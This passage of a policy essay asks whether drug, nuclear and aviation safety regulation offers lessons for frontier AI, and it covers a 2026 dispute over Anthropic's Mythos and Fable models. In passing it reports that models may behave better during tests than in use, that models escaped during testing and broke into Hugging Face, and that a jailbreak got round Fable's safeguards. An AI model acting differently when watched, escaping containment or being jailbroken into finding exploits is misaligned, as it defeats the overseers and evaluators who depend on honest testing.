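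Peltzman estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that the law kept off the market, and about $50 million from weaker price competition. The law saved at most $100 million to $150 million of spending on ineffective drugs, and he thought more than half of this saving would have come anyway as doctors learned which drugs didn't work. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year. Peltzman found no sign that the industry had gained and thought the law was hard to explain as a disguised cartel, so if he is right, it was a government failure without regulatory capture.

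### Challenges to the estimate

Peltzman's projection extends a simple equation, fitted to 15 years of data, through a period when drug research was changing. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His equation accounts for that fall, but it cannot rule out every other cause of the later decline, such as a shortage of good research ideas.

Peltzman compared the United States with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a drop of 54 per cent relative to Britain. His equation implies a drop of 66 per cent for the same years. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the law greatly reduced innovation, though perhaps by less than he estimated. He argued that the comparison understates the effect, because many British drugs came from firms that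 also sold in the United States and had to consider its rules.

Peltzman's evidence that the law did not improve the quality of new drugs is weaker. Using the American Medical Association's reviews, he classed 8 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, but only 2 of 94 from 1964–70. The drop is what one would expect if the FDA had been screening out bad drugs, though the numbers are small and Peltzman argued that little money had been wasted on such drugs.

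The article's most important gap for the AI debate is that it does not cover safety. Peltzman wrote that his analysis was "inadequate when applied to unusually harmful or beneficial drugs". In a longer study, he compared occasional disasters like thalidomide with delays to major cures and concluded that counting both made the law look worse. Seidman calls that comparison "highly speculative" because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented, how many cures it had delayed or what money value to put on either. The well-measured part of Peltzman's work is therefore about drugs that were neither disasters nor breakthroughs.

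### Later evidence on drug approval

Daniel Klein and Tabarrok collected the case against the FDA on a website, part of which appears in *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020). They compare the years before and after 1962, the United States and other countries, and approved and "off-label" uses of drugs. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for others without further proof that it works. Klein and Tabarrok take the success of this practice as evidence that medicine could manage without requiring proof of effectiveness. Off-label use is weaker evidence against requiring safety tests, since every drug that doctors use this way has already passed a safety review.

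According to an older article from the Cato Institute, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while British patients continued to get them. High blood pressure is common and causes strokes, so a delay of several years probably killed many people.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines on its reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, far more than the at most 56,000 years lost to drugs that were later withdrawn for safety reasons. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data.

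Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, worked out how strict the agency should be for each of 25 deadly diseases. A trial can mislead in two ways, and leaving aside the patients in the trial itself, the expected cost of relying on it is roughly

qαH + (1 − q)βL

where q is the probability that the drug does not work, α is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and β is the chance that a good one fails. H is the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects, and L is the loss from rejecting a good one. For a trial of a given size, a stricter threshold lowers α but raises β, so the best threshold depends on H and L. Regulators normally set α at 2.5 per cent whatever the disease.

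For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, so the FDA was about ten times too strict. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, which means the agency was too lax. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), an earlier version of the paper, put the figure at 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 per cent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. It calls criticism of regulators that ignores the severity of the disease "uninformed and vacuous". A fixed standard is too strict for some diseases and too lax for others, and an AI regulator would make the same mistake if it applied one test to both a customer-service chatbot and a model that can break into computer networks.

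Mulligan (2022), revisiting Peltzman's work half a century later, points out that people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to remedies outside the FDA's control, which nobody has shown to be safe or effective. Most studies omit this harm. Similarly, a company that cannot yet buy the newest AI model may use an open-weight model with fewer safeguards.

This research shows that the FDA has often been too slow, especially with drugs for fatal diseases, but not that patients would be better off without any drug approval. Most of the studies concern the requirement to prove effectiveness or the speed of review, and none measures the disasters that the safety requirement has prevented since 1938.

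### Nuclear power

The cost of building American nuclear plants rose steeply after the late 1960s. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus calculated in 2016 that reactors begun around 1967 cost $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, and that those begun five years later cost $1,800 to $2,500. Reactors still under construction in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, cost as much as $11,000.

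The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that "regulatory ratcheting" had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation. Regulators kept adding requirements and almost never removed any. Many of the new requirements arrived during construction, so crews had to tear out finished work while interest accumulated on the loans. Critics also object to the rule that radiation doses must be as low as reasonably achievable, because it sets no fixed point at which a plant is safe enough. If plants become cheaper to run, regulators can call more protection reasonable because owners can afford it.

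A more detailed 2020 study of five decades of construction costs, by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, supports only part of this account. Indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the concrete shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety rules explained only part of that increase. Poor productivity also contributed, though changing rules may have caused some of it. Lovering and colleagues found that costs fell over time in South Korea, which also has a nuclear safety regulator. Strict rules therefore do not have to make plants unaffordable if builders can repeat a standard design.

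Not building nuclear plants also caused deaths, because coal supplied much of the missing electricity. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from coal power in Europe killed about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would kill nearly 200 people annually at that rate. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that the world's nuclear plants had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution. Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that nuclear power would have prevented up to 9.5 million more deaths if it had kept growing at its early pace.

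Lang's figure is an upper limit that depends on a generous assumption about growth, and safety regulators are not responsible for all of it. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive. But even a tenth of Lang's figure is hundreds of times the 4,000 or so deaths that United Nations agencies expected from Chernobyl among the people most exposed to its radiation. If regulation caused even a modest share of the decline, it could have caused many more deaths than it prevented. Nuclear power is good evidence that a safety regulator can do great harm by considering only one source of danger.

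### Car safety and aviation

Peltzman also wrote the best-known study of safety rules that failed to reduce deaths. From the mid-1960s the federal government required seat belts, padded dashboards and similar equipment in new cars. Engineers thought annual road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without them. In 1975 Peltzman reported that the rules had not reduced deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and cancelled out the benefit. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians died. If the extra deaths had outnumbered the lives saved, the rules would have backfired by raising the risk they were meant to lower.

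Later tests have not supported such a large effect. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat belt use by comparing American states that made belts compulsory at different times. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had claimed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers killed more people outside the car. The federal road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960, though that number includes equipment that manufacturers would have installed without a rule. Drivers may well drive less carefully in safer cars, but not enough to undo most of the benefit.

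Commercial aviation has a much better record than drugs or nuclear power. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight was about one in 13.7 million boardings in 2018–22, compared with one in 350,000 in 1968–77. Air travel also grew greatly and became cheaper over those years, despite strict safety rules.

Regulation is only part of the reason flying became safer. Jet engines also became more reliable, and airlines have strong commercial reasons to be careful because they lose customers after a crash. But aviation allows an unusually direct comparison of two regulators in the same industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of an agency that kept new airlines out, set routes and fares until Congress deregulated them in 1978. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety, and flying kept getting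 safer. Expectations about regulators based only on the Civil Aeronautics Board would therefore be wrong about the FAA.

Aviation regulators can study crashes and the far more numerous near misses that pilots report in confidence. An incident-reporting law could give an AI regulator similar information about small failures, but the regulator would still have nothing to study before a disaster with no precedent.

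### Where approval regulation fits frontier AI

Daniel Carpenter, whose theory of protection without capture was discussed earlier, has also written a history of the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether the agency's methods suit AI. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. To sell a product, a company has to produce evidence in a form the regulator accepts. It also has reason to behave well after one approval, since it will soon need another.

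The system works for drugs because several conditions hold, and frontier AI meets only some of them. The table summarises their comparison.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule | A model that others can modify or build into new systems |
| Known developers | Companies register the drugs they test on people | A few well-known companies, though cheaper training could add many more |
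| Tests that measure the danger | Known harms, such as liver damage, and large samples | Few established signs of catastrophic risk |
| Testing that outsiders can see | Regulators follow the trials | Developers control most of the information |
| Detection of violations | Doctors, insurers and pharmacies notice unapproved drugs | Large training runs need visible amounts of computing power, but labs abroad may escape control |

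Carpenter and Ezell consider testing and enforcement the biggest obstacles. Researchers running a drug trial can count how many of several thousand patients suffer liver damage, but AI testers can't observe repeated catastrophes, so they have to imagine how one might happen and look for the abilities it would require. Regulators also tested banks against imagined scenarios before 2008, but their tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. AI models may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

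AI models may also need approval at an earlier stage than drugs do. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anybody, but thieves can steal an unreleased model and misuse it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should also have to approve large training runs. Models have since escaped during testing and broken into Hugging Face, which supports their concern.

Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish studies after it approves their drugs. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. American bank regulators, by contrast, employ tens of thousands of examiners. An AI agency with a few hundred staff would probably oversee companies more as the FDA follows up on these studies than as bank regulators supervise banks.

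Some of the differences favour AI regulation. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can do it, and the data centres are hard to hide. In an earlier draft of *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) raised the possibility that AI rules may also be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. That would weaken the argument that regulation is as hard to undo as a dangerous technology. The draft carries a warning to cite it with caution.

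Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval of AI may not exist yet but could develop. The FDA began with a 1906 law that only let the government inspect drugs and remove bad ones from sale, and it gained the power to block drugs in advance in the 1930s. Regulators could learn what to measure from lighter AI rules, such as reporting requirements. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the weakness of this gradual approach is that the first catastrophe may be hard to recover from.

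### Chilson's case against an "FDA for AI"

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, makes the fullest case against AI licensing from the record of drug approval in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. He wrote it after a White House adviser said the government might let developers release advanced models only after proving them safe, as with drugs. His main example is propranolol, a beta blocker. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. He cites estimates that delays in approving beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year.

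Chilson argues that compulsory approval would do more harm in AI than in drugs. Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, while an AI model is often out of date in 10 to 15 months. Delaying a drug holds back treatment of one disease, but delaying a model could slow medical research, computer security and much of the economy at once. He expects large companies to survive the delays and start-ups to fail, and he thinks that requiring approval for a system that produces speech may violate the First Amendment. He wants the government to support voluntary testing and respond quickly to specific threats.

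The comparison of times is misleading because the 10 to 15 years cover everything from a drug's discovery to its registration, including all the laboratory work and trials. The FDA usually aims to finish its own review in less than a year. That is still too long for a model that lasts 15 months, so Chilson's point holds for an agency as slow as the FDA, but not for a test that takes a few weeks.

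He is also right that a fair safety assessment has to include the benefits that a delay postpones. But the loss from a delayed model is the difference between that model and the best one already available. A hospital waiting for a new AI model can keep using the previous one, whereas a patient with an untreatable cancer has no older drug to use. The reasoning of Isakov and colleagues therefore implies that delaying the AI model should usually do less harm. The harm would be greater if the new model could do something no earlier one could, or if delays to successive models added up.

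Chilson gives much less attention to the harms that approving AI models could prevent. He acknowledges "some dangerous uses" but doesn't estimate how likely or how bad they are. His argument works well if the worst harm an AI model can do is comparable to that of a bad drug, but if a model could cause a disaster far larger than thalidomide, the deaths from slow drug approval cannot settle whether requiring approval for AI models would be worthwhile.

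### When weak rules reduce safety

The FDA and the NRC are examples of rules that were too strict, or strict about the wrong things. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a rule can also fail by being too weak. Their model has a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue from the finished product. In the simplest version their profits are

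developer: δrb₁ − c₀b₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rb₁ − c₁(b₁ − b₀)²

The developer brings the system to safety level b₀, and the specialist raises it to b₁. Customers pay r for each unit of safety in the final product, and the developer receives a share δ of that revenue. The parameters c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the two firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25, the specialist doubles it to 0.5, and each earns about 0.19. Now suppose a regulator requires only the specialist to reach at least 0.49. The developer stops spending on safety because the specialist must meet the standard anyway. The specialist does all the work and stops at exactly 0.49. The finished product is slightly less safe than before, the developer's profit rises to about 0.25, and the specialist earns almost nothing.

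With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. A standard below 0.375 has no effect, because a developer that stopped spending on safety would lose more revenue than it saved. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split that gives both firms a share of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind makes the product less safe.

Requirements on both firms can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Each firm wants the other to spend more on safety but cannot rely on a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise credible. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for regulation other than shutting out competitors, so a developer's support for a rule is weaker evidence of attempted capture than it looks.

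The result is a reason for caution about leaving general-purpose models alone and regulating only how businesses use them, but it should not be taken as a prediction. The theoretical model assumes that customers reward every improvement in safety and that no harm falls on outsiders, unlike in the earlier hospital example. It also represents safety as a single number, so fewer chatbot errors and a lower chance of catastrophe count as the same kind of improvement.

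### Regulators that fail towards delay

Some people who fear AI accept nearly everything critics say about the FDA and the NRC, but see it as a reason to regulate AI. They argue that if safety regulators tend to block too much, and the danger comes from building powerful AI too quickly, a regulator would help by slowing development.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, made this reply in a 2023 account of a debate about pausing AI. He argues that regulation "fails in a predictable direction", generally stopping the bad things but many good things as well. American medicines are mostly safe and effective, but there are too few of them, and people die waiting. San Francisco doesn't have a problem with badly built new homes, but it approves hardly any new housing. A similar AI regulator would be far too cautious and might slow progress by orders of magnitude. Alexander thinks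 this would be depressing for someone who expects AI to cause nothing worse than spam, but possibly acceptable to someone who fears that it will destroy the world.

He supports the argument by claiming that no American nuclear plant was built between 1975 and 2023. In fact, utilities completed dozens of reactors in that period, most of them begun before or soon after the NRC opened, though they did nearly stop starting new ones.

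Regulators are not always too cautious. The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and after the second crash it grounded the aircraft later than most other countries did. The FDA and the NRC also became so cautious only after visible disasters. The FDA gained its power to block unsafe drugs in 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and nuclear rules became much stricter after Three Mile Island. An AI regulator would start work without a disaster of that size behind it. It would also face large companies that lose money every week they wait and can complain loudly, so the harm from delay would be much more visible than it was for heart patients in the 1960s.

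Delay would also do less good if development moved abroad. A foreign drug company has to satisfy the FDA to sell to Americans, and the United States avoids the risk of a meltdown at a domestic reactor by not building it. But a model trained in another country could still harm people in the United States. Participants in the 2023 debate feared that the researchers least concerned about safety would be the first to leave. Carpenter and Ezell agree that common international rules matter far more for AI than for drugs. They also report that European drug regulation moved towards the stricter American standards, so countries do not always compete by lowering theirs. Control over advanced chips would give the United States some influence over foreign developers, but that influence would probably weaken as other countries learned to make their own chips.

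Delaying AI could cause deaths, as delaying new drugs does. More than 60 million people die worldwide each year. If advanced AI eventually led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. Alexander accepts a version of this objection. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, but thought there was more than a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe or serious decline over the next century without AI. He therefore favours short, carefully designed pauses over an agency that stops progress indefinitely. That weakens his own reply, since the FDA and the NRC are permanent agencies whose delays have no planned end.

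Military exemptions are another problem. The NRC licenses civilian power stations but not the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, and the Navy kept building those while civilian construction almost stopped. The European Union's AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes. If an agency enforcing such a law caused too much delay, it would hold back the models that doctors and businesses use while armed forces continued to develop their own.

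## Governments as a source of AI danger

A military exemption from safety rules matters most if armed forces would use AI dangerously, and some sceptics of regulation think they would. These sceptics think a law that gives governments more control over AI could increase the danger, as well as causing waste and delay, because governments want powerful AI for their own purposes.

### Maxwell Tabarrok's argument

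Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, made this case in his 2024 essay "AI Regulation is Unsafe". He accepts that AI companies may be putting the world at risk, but doesn't think this alone justifies involving the government. Like Buchanan, he treats a government as a collection of people pursuing their own interests, and thinks those interests would make the danger worse.

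His first premise is that governments are short-sighted. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm live in other countries or have not been born, and neither group can vote in the next election. He points to public debt and climate change, where governments have left large burdens to later generations. Officials will therefore care much less about catastrophic risk than safety advocates hope.

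The second premise is that governments compete violently with one another. A model that can find weaknesses in an enemy's computers is valuable to an army, and a government that fears its rivals will want such a model early. Governments therefore have the most reason to speed up the most dangerous uses of AI.

The third premise is Olson's point that governments favour small, organised groups. A profession that fears losing work to AI can lobby for restrictions on the uses that threaten it, even when those uses would benefit almost everybody else. If all three premises hold, government involvement will speed up the dangerous uses of AI and restrict the beneficial ones.

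Nuclear technology is a precedent. A contributor to a 2024 discussion on Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's newsletter, said the world got nuclear weapons that could kill everyone many times over but too little clean energy. Another replied that people use AI directly, so its benefits are easier to appreciate.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes one way a rule could do this. In its fictional example, an agency controls who may use large amounts of computing power. It approves requests from leading AI companies and from defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir because officials regard them as national assets, but turns down a small team that wants to run a risk-free experiment on how models work. Krueger found that licensing systems reward whatever officials can easily recognise, such as factory capacity, and a small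 research group has little of that kind.

### Comparing governments with companies

Demsetz's rule requires comparing governments with the companies that would otherwise decide, and the comparison favours governments on short-sightedness. Suppose an AI disaster would do $100 trillion of harm, a quarter of it in the United States. A president who cared only about Americans would count $25 trillion of that harm, and would still count $2.5 trillion after discounting harm beyond the next election by 90%. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, and its managers may be short-sighted too. Election cycles also matter less if the danger is only a few years away, and officials have a personal reason to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone, including their families.

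Violent competition is a stronger premise, because companies do not fight wars. But governments want military AI with or without a safety law, so the premise supports Maxwell Tabarrok's conclusion only if the law leads them to do more than they would have done anyway. It could do so by giving officials technical staff, legal powers or early knowledge of what new models can do. An agency that secretly tests whether a model can break into networks also learns how useful the model would be for espionage. A law that makes developers publish their test results gives the state no such advantage, since everyone else can read them.

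The history of biological weapons is mixed evidence on whether governments will give up dangerous weapons. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and an international convention banned such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) thinks that AI treaties would work less well than nuclear ones. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but he argues that a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one doing ordinary commercial work. In his view, secretive societies could cheat on a treaty while open ones kept to it, so it would mainly restrain the countries that worry others least. Koonin is more pessimistic about detection than Carpenter and Ezell, who think large training runs are hard to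 hide. He still accepts that domestic oversight can make a country's own developers more open and accountable.

Koonin also gives a reason to doubt Maxwell Tabarrok's third premise. Cancer doctors, farmers, software developers and teachers all benefit from AI, and Koonin expects them to be too numerous and vocal for any government to hold back development for long. If he is right, broad limits on useful AI will not last, though a profession might still win a narrow rule that protects its own work.

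Sceptics of regulation disagree about rivalry between states. Cochrane told the Cato Institute that competition between countries is one of the best protections against governments switching AI off to preserve old ways of doing things. Maxwell Tabarrok sees the same competition as a main source of danger. Both could be right, since rivalry discourages governments from stopping AI, whether useful or dangerous. Unlike these sceptics, Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries need stronger rules. Abiri accepts that AI raises real questions of national security, but argues that dismantling safety oversight to stay ahead makes countries less secure.

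### How an AI agency might find new work

Ball similarly distrusted regulators, but without assuming that governments want AI for war. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he used an early version of California's SB 1047 to imagine how a well-intentioned agency would change over 10 or 20 years. He assumed that AI will eventually threaten the income of politically powerful groups and that regulators respond to pressure from such groups.

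The draft bill would have set up a Frontier Model Division to deal with catastrophic risks. Ball asked what its staff would do all day. If somebody used AI to shut down a city's water treatment plant, the FBI would take over the case. Without such an attack, the staff would have little to do except file developers' safety certificates, and they would want to prove their value.

He then supposed that many parents started teaching their children at home with AI and that public schools had to lay off teachers. The teachers' unions would ask legislators to act, and the legislators would turn to the agency that understood AI. The agency would have no authority over education, but it would probably already supervise the general-purpose models teaching the children. Its staff could re-examine a developer's certificate and decide that it did not give "reasonable assurance" of safety. They might demand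 internal records or help bring a lawsuit, and grateful legislators could reward the agency with more staff and wider powers.

The bill also let the division change the amount of computing power at which a modified version of a covered model came under the law. Ball saw nothing to stop the division from setting a different threshold for each industry, or one so low that the law would cover almost every model used in education or legal services.

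The story is plausible because vague standards and staff with spare time could be enough to produce this outcome, even without corruption. Some of its details applied only to drafts of the bill. Later amendments removed the new division, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). A law can make this kind of expansion harder by defining the harm precisely. An official under pressure to punish a developer over schools could then answer that the law covers only attacks causing mass casualties or very large losses.

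The nearest American example, the AI Safety Institute set up under President Biden, had no power to approve models and did not grow into a general regulator of AI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that its standards would no longer limit innovators. This supports Ball's assumption that agencies respond to political pressure, but in this case the pressure narrowed the agency's work.

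Ball's readers raised several objections in the discussion on Hyperdimensional. One thought a minimal law might prevent a worse one, because politicians would regulate in a panic after the first scandal if no agency existed. Ball called the concern reasonable but said there were much cheaper answers than a permanent agency. Another reader supported SB 1047 despite expecting regulatory capture. That reader agreed that such laws make the world worse if catastrophic risks never appear, but considered this acceptable in exchange for protection if they do. Ball replied that he could probably not persuade someone who accepted that tradeoff, but that many supporters believed the laws would have hardly any downsides.

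A third reader compared the agency with an army, arguing that a country doesn't leave an invasion to the police just because the invaders are committing crimes. Ball's example of the water plant is weak on this point, because the FBI would arrive after the attack, while a safety agency is meant to prevent it. Ball answered that if catastrophic risks became visible, the political mood would change and government would give some agency more power. The mood changed within two years, as he had predicted.

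### Approval and censorship

Cochrane worries that if AI models need regulatory approval, officials will use that power to control what the models say. He argued in his interview with the Cato Institute that a chatbot passes knowledge from some people to others, which makes it a means of communication and "catnip for censorship". In his view, a regulator judging a model's safety would begin by asking it who really won the 2020 election, or about Tiananmen Square. China already controls what its models say on such subjects.

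The danger is greater when a law requires approval before a model's release than when it punishes harm afterwards. A developer whose new model is waiting for permission loses money every day, so an official can get changes without a formal order. The developer may also guess what officials want and change the model before submitting it. In either case, there would be no refusal for the public to see or for a court to review.

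Cochrane's examples also show how to limit the power. An agency can test whether a model is able to break into a hospital's network without asking it about elections. A statute could restrict the test to named abilities and forbid the agency to consider the political content of a model's answers. Officials could still fail a model on a technical pretext, so the restriction would be much more effective if they had to publish their reasons and defend them in court.

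### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

The United States had no federal law on frontier AI safety at the start of 2026, and the administration did not want one. President Trump had revoked Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term. In February 2026, the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's refusal to allow "all lawful use" of its models.

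In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted it to selected organisations. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that the White House opposed a plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Its main reason was security, but it also worried that Anthropic would not have enough computing power left for government customers, which Anthropic denied. Meanwhile, officials were trying to get Mythos into more government agencies, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it to search for flaws in Microsoft's products.

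Maxwell Tabarrok's argument predicts less access for businesses and more for the state, as happened here. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agency that finds a flaw in Microsoft's software may report it to the company to be fixed. But the officials deciding how many companies could use the model also wanted it for themselves.

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would require developers to prove new models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). That week Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the technology industry and other White House officials resisted the proposal. Tech Policy Press reported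 that even after officials had rewritten the draft to forbid compulsory licensing, David Sacks feared voluntary reviews would eventually become mandatory. Koonin says the president withdrew one draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

The version he signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

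Two clauses in Section 5 of the order weaken this promise. One preserves any power an agency already has by law, and the other prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. Section 3(c) therefore stopped officials from using the new framework as a basis for compulsory licensing, but not from restricting a model under an older law.

### The export order

Soon after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a commercial version of Mythos with strong safeguards against misuse. The government's voluntary framework did not exist yet. On 12 June, ten days after the president had disclaimed licensing, the company received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national.

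According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to comply. The company said the letter cited national security but gave no details. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, somebody had used the technique to find a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find these flaws without a jailbreak, and that a standard this strict would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

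The company had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and outsiders cannot check its account because the government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. This law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security calls the Anthropic order's breadth unprecedented because it applied to foreigners everywhere.

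The government lifted the restrictions in stages. By 27 June it had cleared Mythos 5 for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure (MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026)). On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers began to regain access the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Bove called the result a fragile truce.

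These facts fit either explanation of the government's motives. The government had treated Mythos as a security risk for two months and gave access first to defenders of infrastructure, which is consistent with a real fear of cyberattacks. But it acted against a company it was already fighting, and if Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, it did not act against other models that could do the same thing. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* concluded that the order looked more like a personal vendetta than a policy. If the government had published its reasons, people could have judged which explanation was right.

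The episode does not support Cochrane's specific prediction, since nobody has reported that officials demanded changes to the models' political answers. Platformer reported in May that critics of the White House's plans had a related fear, that the administration would use control over releases to pressure companies for favours. The episode gives more support to that fear. Anthropic got its models back only after private negotiations, so the public does not know everything that either side asked for.

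The episode also does not fit the usual account of regulatory capture. Reason magazine predicts that AI rules will end up protecting companies that are already doing well, but the government's first severe intervention was against a leading developer, the one best known for requesting regulation.

The order may also have increased the rivalry that worries Maxwell Tabarrok. Foreign governments and businesses learned that Washington could cut off their access to a leading model overnight, which gives them a reason to build their own or buy from other countries.

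### Licensing without a licensing law

Ball had worked on AI policy for the same administration and describes himself as inclined to sympathise with its decisions. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, written while the models were still unavailable, he compared the dispute to a hypothetical one in a country with a large drug industry but no FDA. A company announces a drug that cures cancer at one dose and kills at a slightly higher one. The government offers a voluntary safety review, which the company skips because it has done its own tests. A few patients are hospitalised, and the government bans the drug indefinitely without making clear what would get the ban lifted. Within a few weeks, the country has gone from almost no control over drugs to stricter control than any expert would recommend.

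Ball concluded that frontier developers now needed "an explicit green light from the government", whatever the executive order said. He thought both sides had behaved badly, and that Anthropic should have known to be careful. One reader asked what more the company could have done. The reader suspected that officials would still have acted as soon as someone found a partial jailbreak, even if Anthropic had waited for the new framework and passed the review.

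Ball was most critical of how officials had made the decision. He thought politics should settle how much risk a country accepts and what counts as unfair conduct by a developer, but he saw the seriousness of a particular jailbreak as a technical question. In his view, White House officials had answered it in a hurry, without much expertise and with a grudge against the company. The real FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons set out in law. It must explain its decision in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Ball said he did not want an FDA for AI, but he called on Congress to pass a law restraining both the industry and the government. He would leave many technical judgments to private bodies under public supervision.

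In the Cato Institute's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) similarly argues that the arrangement might be worse than an "FDA for AI", which he also opposes. Nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous to sell or safe again. A formal system would at least have to act on technical grounds, publish its reasons and answer to Congress. Londoño adds that companies that skip the supposedly voluntary tests can now expect retaliation. He too wants Congress to legislate a system limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulator.

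His comparison is convincing on procedure but less so on delay. The export order lasted 18 days, while the FDA took years to extend its approval of propranolol to high blood pressure. An agency that held back every new model for six months would probably do more economic harm than an occasional order like this one. But businesses can plan for a review they know about, and Anthropic's customers lost both models with no warning.

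Londoño's claim about retaliation goes beyond the evidence, since one case cannot show what happens to every company that skips the tests. Anthropic also says it worked with the US government on testing Fable's safeguards before the release, so it had not refused all cooperation.

### Which law the episode supports

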